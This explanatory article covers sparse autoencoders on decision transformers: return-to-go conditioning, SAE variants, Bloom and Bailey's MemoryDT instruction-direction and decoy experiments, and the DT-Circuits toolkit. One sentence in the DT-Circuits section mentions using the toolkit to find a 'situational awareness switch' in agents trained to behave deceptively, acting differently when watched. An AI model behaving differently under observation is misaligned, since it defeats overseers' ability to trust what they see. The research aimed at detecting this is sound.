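# Sparse autoencoders on decision transformers and other sequence-model agents

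## What are decision transformers and sparse autoencoders?

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses an agent's next action from a record of the episode so far and the total reward the user wants. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler network that researchers train on another network's internal activity, hoping to split that activity into parts a person can name. Most work with sparse autoencoders concerns language models. Researchers don't yet know how much of what they have learned from that work applies to decision transformers, which read rewards, observations and actions instead of text.

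Language models and decision transformers share an architecture, the transformer. It turns each token in a sequence (in text, a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In GPT-style transformers, which include the decision transformer, a causal mask prevents each position from using information from later ones.

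### Decision transformers

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent through estimates of future reward, which the algorithm revises as rewards come in. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) replaced this with sequence prediction in *Decision Transformer*. Their model learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) and never acts in the environment during training, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The recordings may come from good or bad players, so a model that only imitated them would perform somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues therefore labelled each step with the total reward from that step to the end of the episode.

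The label is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the trajectory ends at step $T$, then

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

In training, a program computes this value from the record with the benefit of hindsight. The first value, $\hat{R}_1$, equals the return of the whole trajectory, as Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, note in their extension of the method to agents that go on learning by acting. The model then receives the trajectory as an interleaved sequence:

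$$\underbrace{\hat{R}_1,\ s_1,\ a_1}_{\text{first step}},\ \underbrace{\hat{R}_2,\ s_2,\ a_2}_{\text{second step}},\ \dots,\ \underbrace{\hat{R}_T,\ s_T,\ a_T}_{\text{last step}}$$

A return-to-go is a single number, a state may be an image or a list of measurements, and an action may be a button press or a set of joint forces. Each token type therefore has its own learned linear layer, which projects the raw input to a common vector size and is followed by a normalisation step. For image states, a convolutional network replaces the linear layer. The model also learns one vector for each timestep and adds it to all three of that step's tokens, whereas a standard language model has a separate vector for each position. A decision transformer that reads the last $K$ timesteps handles $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 (90 tokens) for most of their Atari games and to 50 (150 tokens)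 for Pong. The networks can be very small. MemoryDT, which Joseph Bloom trained on a gridworld memory task, has three layers.

The original design predicts the next action from the state position. At $s_t$, the causal mask gives the model access to $\hat{R}_t$, $s_t$ and everything earlier, but not to $a_t$. Training compares the output at that position with the recorded action, using cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. (Chen and colleagues' pseudocode labels the chosen positions "actions", but their prose description is the one to follow, because the action token already contains the answer.) Chen and colleagues found that also training the model to predict states or returns did not improve performance. The return and action positions, two of every three, therefore have no prediction target, and what the model computes there matters only if a state position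 picks it up through attention.

A short example shows how the tokens come about. Suppose an agent walks through a small grid and reaches the goal on its third move, with rewards 0, 0 and 1. Then $\hat{R}_1 = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1$, $\hat{R}_2 = 0 + 1 = 1$ and $\hat{R}_3 = 1$, and the trajectory becomes nine tokens:

$$(1, s_1, a_1, 1, s_2, a_2, 1, s_3, a_3)$$

The model must predict $a_1$ from $(1, s_1)$, then $a_2$ from $(1, s_1, a_1, 1, s_2)$, and so on. A failed episode with rewards 0, 0, 0 would have a return-to-go of 0 at every step. In a task whose only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go therefore labels the episode as a success or failure at every step. In tasks with frequent rewards, the return-to-go instead falls as the agent collects them.

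At test time there is no recorded episode from which to compute the return-to-go, so the user supplies $\hat{R}_1$. The environment supplies $s_1$, and after each action the program subtracts the reward received, so that $\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t$. If the user asks for a return of 0 instead of 1, the sequence opens with $(0, s_1)$ instead of $(1, s_1)$, but the state token enters the network as the same vector. Any change in the first action must therefore start at the return-to-go token and reach the state position through attention. Whether the action changes depends on the recordings. If the failed episodes turned left where the successful ones turned right, a request for 0 will favour the left turn. If both groups moved alike at that point, the model has not been trained to predict different actions for the two requests. Once the first actions differ, the later states differ too,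 so comparing later actions no longer isolates the effect of the return-to-go.

An agent may also obtain a different return from the one requested. If it receives a request for 0 but reaches the goal anyway, subtracting the reward gives $-1$, a value that never appears in the training data for this task. When Zheng and colleagues let their model collect new episodes, the return it obtained could differ from the one they had requested, so they relabelled each episode with the actual return before training on it.

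Chen and colleagues illustrated the method's appeal with a shortest-path problem on a graph, where the agent receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches the goal. They trained the model only on random walks, but obtained optimal paths by conditioning on the highest possible return at each node.

Several other sequence models resemble the decision transformer. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy recorded actions without a return-to-go, so the user cannot request a better or worse performance. Models trained on moves alone, such as a transformer that reads the move list of a board game, receive no rewards and no picture of the board, so any knowledge of the position has to come from the moves. Vision-language-action policies control robots from camera images and a written instruction, which takes the place of the requested return. They build on a model already trained on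 images and text.

Comparing the decision transformer with behavioural cloning gives some idea of how much the return-to-go contributes. On Atari, Chen and colleagues used the same network for both and removed only the return-to-go for cloning. The decision transformer scored 267.5 against 138.9 on Breakout and 106.1 against 85.2 on Pong, where 100 is a professional player's score. On Qbert it scored 15.4 against 17.3, but this difference means little because scores varied widely over the three training runs. In simulated locomotion tasks, they also tried cloning only the best-scoring part of the data. The decision transformer was competitive with cloning the best such subset on most of these tasks, which suggests that the return-to-go largely selects among the behaviours in the recordings. If so, there should be a trace of that selection inside the network.

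### Sparse autoencoders

Examining neurons one at a time often fails to reveal such a trace. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives each property its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, so reading one picks up a little of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few properties are present at once. Each neuron then helps represent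 many properties, which would explain the odd mixtures. There is even less reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to represent a single property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a meaningful direction may point anywhere.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's next token with certainty but must guess among three options for the other inputs, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the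 model always guesses between two options, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although one neuron can hardly be said to store several directions.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and rebuilds it from a longer code $f$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

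$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left( \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1 \right)$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $X$ is the set of activation vectors used for training. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of activations. The columns together form the dictionary, and one entry of $f$ together with its column is a feature. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features by adding up the entries of $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In a decision transformer, one would hope to find, for example, a feature that is active when a key is in view. However, the loss doesn't require features to be understandable to people, and it doesn't determine whether returns, states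 and actions should share a dictionary.

Recovering $m$ numbers from a smaller number $n$ is normally impossible, because many different codes give the same vector. Requiring the code to be sparse narrows the choice. Some search methods find sparse codes better than a single encoder step does, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these methods might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use.

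The penalty in the loss, known as L1, is a substitute for the number of active features. That number changes in jumps, so it gives training no gradient to follow, whereas L1 does. One problem with L1 is that the autoencoder can lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by making the entries of $f$ small and the columns of $W_d$ long. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every column at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, instead multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

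The other problem is shrinkage. Suppose there is only one feature, with true strength $a$, and its column has length one. The loss is then $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Even a strong feature comes out too weak by $\lambda/2$, and a feature with true strength below $\lambda/2$ comes out as zero.

Later designs avoid this by selecting which features can be active without changing their values. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of each token's code and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens receive more features than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's features do not depend on the other tokens in its batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and passes any value above it unchanged. A hard threshold also provides no gradient for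 training, so JumpReLU uses a substitute gradient.

To illustrate the difference, suppose four orthogonal features match token A with strengths 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and token B with strengths 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

| Method | Code for token A | Code for token B | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, with $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.75, 0.35, 0.25, 0 | 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 | $\lambda$ |
| TopK, with $k = 2$ | 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0 | $k$ for each token |
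| BatchTopK, with $k = 2$ | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | $k$ on average |
| JumpReLU, with all thresholds at 0.35 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | $\lambda$, starting thresholds and the substitute gradient |

According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU gives the strongest reconstruction at equal sparsity but needs the most tuning, and better reconstruction does not reliably improve downstream results. They recommend TopK when compute is limited. Most of this evidence comes from the Llama and Gemma families of language models, so the choice of variant for a small decision transformer is based more on convenience than on evidence.

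Researchers describe a trained dictionary with a few standard numbers. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Variance explained measures the reconstruction against the crudest possible guess, the average activation vector:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2\right]}$$

Variance explained is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For all three, L0 (the average number of features active per token) was below 300 and variance explained was at least 65%.

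Many of those features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was roughly 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary still had about 12 million live features, compared with fewer than 3 million in the middle one. These shares depend on the sample, since a feature for a rare situation will look dead if the sample doesn't include that situation. Bricken and colleagues reduced the number of dead features by resampling. At four points in training, they looked for features that had not activated for 12,500 steps and reset them to respond to inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

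A sparse autoencoder can explain much of the variance in activations while missing most of the directions that produced them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. However, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. This bias towards common directions is a particular concern for recorded trajectories, where a decisive event may occur only once in an episode.

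### Anthropic's 2023 study

The study by Bricken and colleagues is the historical reference point for this method. They chose a very simple language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The autoencoders learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, up to 256 times the number of neurons. Most of the close analysis concerned a dictionary with 4,096 features.

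Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron had the same function. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and found a closely matching feature in it (correlation 0.91).

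A larger dictionary divided categories more finely. With 512 features, a single feature covered all of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096, there were three base64 features: one responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to strings that decode to readable text. Bricken and colleagues had not been looking for that last distinction.

To test how much of the layer the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the language model performed. The 4,096-feature dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to performance, and the largest preserved 94.5%. The researchers regard such percentages as overestimates because the baseline, a model with its MLP switched off, is unusually weak.

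They also ran a control in which they shuffled the transformer's weights, destroying whatever it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many features in this dictionary responded to a single token, such as the word "file". Because such features are easy to describe, the automated interpretability test gave the shuffled model a higher median score than the real one, though manual inspection favoured the real model. An autoencoder can evidently produce easily labelled features from a network that has learned nothing, because the input itself has structure.

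As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for studying language models, but Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when training is repeated from a different random seed. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values on real language models. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore cannot establish that an autoencoder's features are meaningful.

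## What have studies of gridworld decision transformers found?

Most of what researchers know about the internals of decision transformers comes from two small models that Joseph Bloom trained and analysed in 2023. Both act in gridworlds, simple environments made of square cells, from the MiniGrid software package. Bloom switched off parts of the network, read its weights and looked for meaningful directions among its input vectors, but he didn't train a sparse autoencoder on either model. His results are still the best available guide to what a sparse autoencoder should find in such a model, because he and his collaborator Jay Bailey tested one of those directions by changing it and measuring the effect on the model's choices.

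### A one-layer model that avoids obstacles

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023) started with Dynamic Obstacles, a task in which an agent must cross a room to a green goal square in the corner while obstacles move at random. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with less for slower routes, and 0 if it survives without reaching it. Walking into a wall or an obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode.

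Bloom trained an agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stored the trajectories it produced while it was still learning, so that the data would include both good and bad play. He then trained decision transformers of several sizes on these trajectories. The one that performed well most reliably had a single layer, a 128-dimensional residual stream and two attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions. Its context covered only one timestep, so it chose each action from two tokens, the return-to-go and the current observation.

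Bloom removed the normalisation steps and some of the nonlinear functions of the original design. This let him write the model's score for each action, called a logit, as a sum of contributions from the input tokens, the two heads and the MLP. The model's behaviour depended clearly on the return he requested:

| Return requested | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | avoids | does not avoid | avoids |
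| 0 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 0.90 | avoids | avoids | enters |

The model matched the requested return less closely when the request was between 0 and 0.90. Asking for 0.3 produced returns closer to 0.8, which Bloom attributed to returns near 0.8 being far more common in the training data.

To find which parts of the network produced each behaviour, Bloom used mean ablation, replacing the output of one component at a time with its average value. Ablating head 1 at a requested return of 0.9 made the agent walk into obstacles. At a requested return of −1, ablating head 0 made the agent enter the goal when approaching from above. When it approached from the left, ablating the MLP had this effect and ablating head 0 did not. The network therefore produced what a person would call one behaviour, avoiding the goal, in at least two ways. A sparse autoencoder trained on such a model might have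 separate features for the two approaches.

Bloom explained obstacle avoidance in more detail by comparing the logits for moving forward and turning right. The return-to-go token enters the network as a vector that favours moving forward when the requested return is positive. If the square ahead is empty, head 1 can copy from this token and add to the forward score. If the square is blocked, head 1 copies from the observation token instead, which removes the return-to-go's contribution and lowers the forward score further. The MLP amplifies the result.

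The model needed this mechanism partly because of a flaw in its input. MiniGrid describes each cell with code numbers for the object and its colour, and Bloom fed these numbers in directly, as if they were quantities. An obstacle has object code 6 and the goal has object code 8, so to the network an obstacle looked like three-quarters of a goal. For the square directly ahead, each unit of the object code added 0.27 to the preference for moving forward over turning right, and each unit of the colour code subtracted 0.742. Bloom's calculation for the four possible contents of that square gives:

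| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push towards moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The observation vector alone discourages walking into walls but hardly distinguishes an obstacle from an empty square. Early versions of the model even avoided the goal, until Bloom trained them more often on the final steps of episodes. He later reported mostly similar results with a better encoding. Some features in a dictionary trained on a gridworld model may reflect how the input is numbered more than anything the agent has learned about the room.

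Bloom called the analysis a proof of concept and not rigorous evidence. He had tuned the training to make the network easy to interpret, and his method relied on the near-linear design. A model with a context of one timestep also can't be used to study how a decision transformer stores information for later use, so he designed his next model for that purpose.

### MemoryDT and the Memory task

Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, introduced MemoryDT, a decision transformer for MiniGrid's Memory task. The agent starts next to an object, either a key or a ball, which Bloom calls the instruction. It walks down a corridor that ends with a key on one side and a ball on the other, the targets. Going to the target that matches the instruction earns a positive reward, and going to the other one earns nothing. Only the instruction and the arrangement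 of the targets change between episodes, so the task has four variants:

| Instruction | Target on the left | Target on the right | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Ball | Left |
| Key | Ball | Key | Right |
| Ball | Key | Ball | Right |
| Ball | Ball | Key | Left |

The correct turn depends on both the instruction and the arrangement of the targets, and knowing only one of them doesn't help the agent choose. Changing either one reverses the correct turn, which makes the relationship an exclusive or (XOR). On the best route, the agent walks forward four times, turns and walks forward again. The instruction is visible only at the start, so the model has to retrieve it from the first observation when it reaches the turn.

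To make training data for the decision transformer, Bloom trained a recurrent network to solve the task and recorded 24,000 episodes of its play. In a third of the episodes, he sampled its actions at temperature 1, which uses the network's own probabilities. In the rest he used temperature 5, which divides the logits by 5 and makes the choices much more random. If one action's logit exceeds another's by 5, for example, the network picks it about 148 times as often at temperature 1 but only 2.7 times as often at temperature 5. The temperature-5 episodes include wrong turns and detours, and some show the agent recovering from them.

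MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each. Its context holds 26 tokens and covers nine timesteps. Each timestep has three tokens except the last, which has no action token because the model hasn't chosen that action yet. The model usually goes to the matching target when the user requests a high return, and usually goes to the other target when the user requests a return of 0.

Bloom's description of MemoryDT gives the residual stream 256 dimensions but the return-to-go vector only 128. The two sizes must match, because the model adds that vector to the residual stream. The correct width is probably 256, since the model has eight attention heads of 32 dimensions each, and the later study of the model also gives the observation vectors 256 entries. A comment under that study puts the model at over a million parameters, and at a width of 256, the attention weights and observation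 vectors alone come to about 1.04 million. The 128 figure matches the Dynamic Obstacles model and may be left over from it. At a width of 256, a sparse autoencoder on MemoryDT's residual stream would take vectors of 256 numbers as input.

MemoryDT receives its observations in a better form than the earlier model. The agent's field of view is a square of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell has 20 yes-or-no entries for its object, colour and state. This gives 980 possible items, such as "key at (2,6)" or "green at (2,3)". The model learns a vector for each item, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors for the items present:

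$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} \mathbb{1}[\text{item } c \text{ is present at } (i,j)]\; e_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the cell's coordinates, $e_{i,j,c}$ is the item's vector, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the item is present and 0 otherwise. The coordinates are relative to the agent, which is always at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start of an episode, the instruction is immediately to the agent's left, at (2,6). If the agent turns, or looks back from the far end of the corridor, the same object appears at other coordinates.

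The input has a separate entry for a key at each of 49 positions, but no entry that means "the instruction is a key". It also doesn't encode that a key at (2,6) and a key at (4,2) can be the same object. If MemoryDT represents the instruction itself, it must have learned to do so in training.

### How Bloom and Bailey found the instruction direction

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, looked for that representation among the item vectors, before any attention or MLP layer acts on them. They first examined the vectors' lengths, which were all about 0.32 at the start of training. Some grew considerably during training, including the vector for a ball at (2,6), where the instruction appears in the first observation. Many others barely changed, presumably because those items rarely occurred or didn't matter.

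Next they measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for keys and balls, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A key and a ball at the same position often had nearly opposite vectors, which makes sense because the two can't occupy the same cell and usually require different actions. Items that occur together, such as a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2), tended to have similar vectors.

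They then clustered the vectors and checked each cluster against the views an agent can have during an episode. One cluster contained keys and balls at (2,6), (0,5), (4,2) and (4,3). The instruction can appear at these positions at the start, after an early turn, or when the agent looks back from the end of the corridor. Other clusters corresponded to the targets as seen from the start and from the end of the corridor.

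Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the instruction vectors to find out what they had in common. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The top two components explained 85.12% of the variance. The first alone explained about 60% and separated keys from balls regardless of position. Bloom and Bailey took this component to be the model's representation of the instruction.

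Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Bloom and Bailey name four positions but later speak of six vectors, which would make three pairs of a key and a ball. If the two vectors in each pair were exact opposites, all six would lie along three lines, and the top two components would explain at least two-thirds of the variance whatever the vectors meant. Even if the lines pointed in random directions, all three keys would have a one-in-four chance of falling on the same side. Stronger evidence comes from vectors outside the chosen set. Bloom and Bailey measured how far every key and ball vector points along the leading component and arranged the results as a map of the agent's view. The component appeared with varying strength at many positions where the instruction might be visible, usually with opposite signs for keys and balls.

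Bloom and Bailey couldn't interpret the other main component. It seemed to show whether the agent saw the instruction from the start or while looking back, but its sign was reversed between keys and balls. It also appeared in the vectors for objects at (3,4), where this explanation doesn't predict it, and was almost absent at (4,3), where it should have been present. They suspected that PCA caused the problem, because it forces the components to be at right angles to each other, and the directions a network learns need not be.

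The same analysis of the target vectors gave two components that explained 83.69% of the variance. One corresponded to the arrangement of the targets seen from the start, and the other to their arrangement seen from the end of the corridor. MemoryDT's input vectors therefore used the same direction for the instruction from both viewpoints but largely separate directions for the targets, with only a weak shared one.

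### The decoy tests

If Bloom and Bailey interpreted the instruction direction correctly, adding certain objects to the model's view should mislead it. When the real instruction is a key, balls placed at other instruction positions should cancel it. Such a scene never occurs in the task, but the observation token is a sum, so an object can be added by adding its vector.

As a made-up example, suppose a key at (2,6) contributes +1 along the instruction direction, and balls at (0,5) and (4,2) contribute −0.9 each. The key and one ball sum to 0.1, so they nearly cancel. Adding the second ball brings the total to −0.8, close to the −1 that a real ball instruction would give.

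Bloom and Bailey tested this at the point where the agent has walked forward four times and must turn left or right. They edited only the first observation and measured the logit difference (LD), here the model's score for turning left minus its score for turning right. They expressed each result as a share of the effect of actually swapping the instruction:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{decoys}} - \text{LD}_{\text{original}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{swapped}} - \text{LD}_{\text{original}}}$$

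A value of 0 means the decoys made no difference, and a value of 1 means they worked as well as a real swap. In the made-up example, if the logit difference changed in proportion to the instruction component, one decoy would have an effect of 0.45 and two would have an effect of 0.9.

The test covered all four variants of the task at two requested returns, 0 and 0.892. With both decoys in place, most effects were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the largest was 0.92. Part of the shortfall occurred because two decoys changed the instruction component less than a real swap did.

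Single decoys gave less regular results. In about half the cases, one decoy had roughly half the effect of two, as addition predicts. In others it had almost no effect. With a ball instruction, the ball-key target arrangement and a requested return of 0, adding a key at (0,5) had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.03 for a key at (4,2). The relationship between the instruction component and the final scores evidently isn't linear, and in some variants it looked more like a threshold than a gradual change.

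Bloom and Bailey also changed the instruction component directly, without adding any objects. The resulting curves closely resembled those from the decoy test, so they concluded that the decoys work entirely through this direction. The similarity is evidence that the direction plays a large role, but it doesn't quite establish that the decoys have no other effect. A stricter test would add the decoys while holding the instruction component at its original value, and check whether their effect disappears.

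Reversing the component usually reversed the model's preferred turn, but not when the targets were in the key-ball arrangement and the requested return was 0.892. Bloom's earlier observations of the model suggest a reason. When the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, MemoryDT often turns right twice at the end of the corridor, looks back at the instruction and only then goes to the correct target. When the instruction is a ball, turning right is correct. The model may therefore favour a right turn under both instructions, for different reasons. If so, the test failed because comparing left and right turns doesn't distinguish these two plans, and the direction itself may be sound.

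The decoys also worked on a second model, MemoryDT-GatedMLP, which has a different type of MLP but the same training data. In this model, their effects were closer to those of a real swap than they were in the original, and sometimes exceeded them. This makes it less likely that the direction is an accident of one training run. But the two networks are very similar and were trained on data with the same correlations, so the result doesn't show that other decision transformers would learn the same direction.

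### What a sparse autoencoder would have to find

Bloom and Bailey found the instruction direction by using PCA, not a sparse autoencoder, on a few input vectors they had chosen based on their knowledge of the task. In their appendix, they mention sparse autoencoders only as an option for language models, where they expected their clustering method to fail. The direction is still a useful target for a sparse autoencoder on MemoryDT because there is independent evidence of what it does.

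A single principal component can cover both keys and balls because it can take positive and negative values. The entries of a sparse code are usually zero or positive, so a dictionary would need two features with nearly opposite directions, one active when the instruction is a key and the other when it is a ball.

To match the PCA result, the key feature would have to respond to an instruction key at (2,6), (0,5) and (4,2), but not to a target key at (5,2). An autoencoder could easily fail to learn this, because the observation token is a sum of item vectors and a dictionary that recovered only those items would reconstruct it very well. Its features, such as "key at (2,6)", would be easy to label but would only repeat what the programmer put in. A large dictionary could also fail in the opposite way, by having one feature for each common view, since little changes in this environment besides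 the instruction, the targets, and the agent's position and direction. Both dictionaries might score well on reconstruction and sparsity without containing the instruction as a concept.

The instruction also appears in only one observation per episode on the usual route, so an autoencoder may miss it. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested missed rare directions. Bloom and Bailey avoided this problem by choosing the relevant vectors themselves. An autoencoder that found the instruction without that help would improve on their method, because nobody would know which vectors to choose in a less familiar task.

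Features would then need to pass the same tests as the PCA direction. Turning off the key feature and turning on the ball feature should change the preferred turn about as much as swapping the instruction does. The dictionary should also predict which decoys will work, ideally including the difference between 0.43 and 0.03 that the PCA direction didn't explain. It might even help explain the component that Bloom and Bailey couldn't interpret, because the directions in a dictionary don't have to be at right angles to each other.

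Bloom and Bailey's directions also say little about the later layers, where the model must combine the instruction with the targets. Another gridworld study suggests that sequence models hold information there that is missing from their input. Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, trained a six-layer transformer on BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions such as "go to the grey key". The model resembles a decision transformer but has an instruction in place of the return-to-go. In one version it received only the instruction, the initial layout and the actions, so it never received the agent's later positions. (In half of the training examples it also received the last state before the goal, because the task was otherwise too hard.)

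Yun and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the current state of the grid from the model's activations at the action tokens. The probes located the agent with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 10.2% for an untrained model. They scored 75.2 in mean average precision at identifying the types of objects in the cells around the agent, compared with 39.8 for assuming that nothing had changed since the start. Across the whole grid, however, the probes scored 64.4, compared with 82.2 for the same assumption. The model's activations seem to represent the agent and its surroundings better than the full layout.

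These probes were two-layer networks, which can compute a property from information spread across the activations even if no single direction represents it. Their success shows that the activations contain the agent's position, but a sparse autoencoder might not find a feature for it.

### DT-Circuits

The documentation for Bloom's code, also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, covers training scripts and an app for watching a model's activations during play, but no sparse autoencoder. In 2026 the developer sadhumitha-s published *DT-Circuits*, an open-source toolkit for analysing decision transformers in MiniGrid. It collects recordings from a PPO agent, trains a decision transformer on them, and then trains TopK sparse autoencoders on the transformer's activations. The user sets the dictionary size relative to the model's width, the number of features $k$ that may be active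 on each token, and the number of episodes from which to collect activations.

The toolkit also offers activation patching, steering (adding a vector to the activations to influence the agent's choices) and an interface for disabling parts of the network while the agent plays. An online demonstration includes autoencoders that the developer has already trained. One advertised use is finding a "situational awareness switch", a feature that differs between watched and unwatched episodes in agents trained to behave deceptively.

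This describes what *DT-Circuits* is meant to do. The project's main documentation gives no L0, variance explained or share of dead features for the supplied autoencoders. It also doesn't list any features with their meanings or report an experiment in which changing a feature changed an agent's behaviour. Someone with the code could produce such results, but so far the project is evidence only that the method is easy to apply to a decision transformer.

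The example settings may also be poorly suited to training an autoencoder. They use 1,000 episodes to train the decision transformer and 500 to collect activations for the autoencoder. If an episode lasted ten steps, 500 episodes would yield 15,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the billions that Bricken and colleagues used. A gridworld is far simpler than written text and may need much less data, but nobody has measured how much. The documentation describes the recordings as expert play. If nearly every episode succeeds, the return-to-go hardly varies, and an autoencoder has little chance to learn features that depend on it. Bloom's mixture of careful and random episodes would be a better starting point.

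As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from a sparse autoencoder trained on a decision transformer. The closest published results come from agents and puzzle-solving models that receive no return-to-go. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found features for an agent's choices in a small transformer that has to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found that replacing the early activations of maze-solving transformers with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions left their behaviour unchanged.

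## Which activations should the autoencoder be trained on?

A sparse autoencoder can only find features that vary in the activations it receives. Anyone training one on a decision transformer must therefore choose where in the network to record activations, which tokens to keep and which episodes to run. No published experiment compares these choices for a decision transformer, but Bloom described MemoryDT in enough detail to work out many of their consequences.

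### Layer and hook point

A hook point is a place in the network where a program copies activations as the model runs. In MemoryDT, the obvious hook points are the residual stream before the first layer and after each of the three layers. A researcher could also record the output of a single attention step or MLP.

Before the first layer, the tokens haven't exchanged any information, so a state vector represents only the current view and the timestep. A dictionary trained on these vectors can't have a feature for an object the agent saw earlier. Bloom's experiments in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* suggest that this changes early in the network. He used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to see how the model's choice changes. Both runs had a requested return of 0 and differed only in the instruction.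 With a key as the instruction, the logits for left and right were almost equal (a difference of −0.066). With a ball, the logit for right was much higher (a difference of −8.275).

Patching indicated that the instruction moves immediately from the first observation to the one where the agent must turn. Training a dictionary on the state position at the turn might therefore recover the instruction from the first layer onwards, even though the object is out of view. When Bloom changed the requested return instead, most of the effect appeared in the middle layer's MLP, although he suspected a mistake in that analysis.

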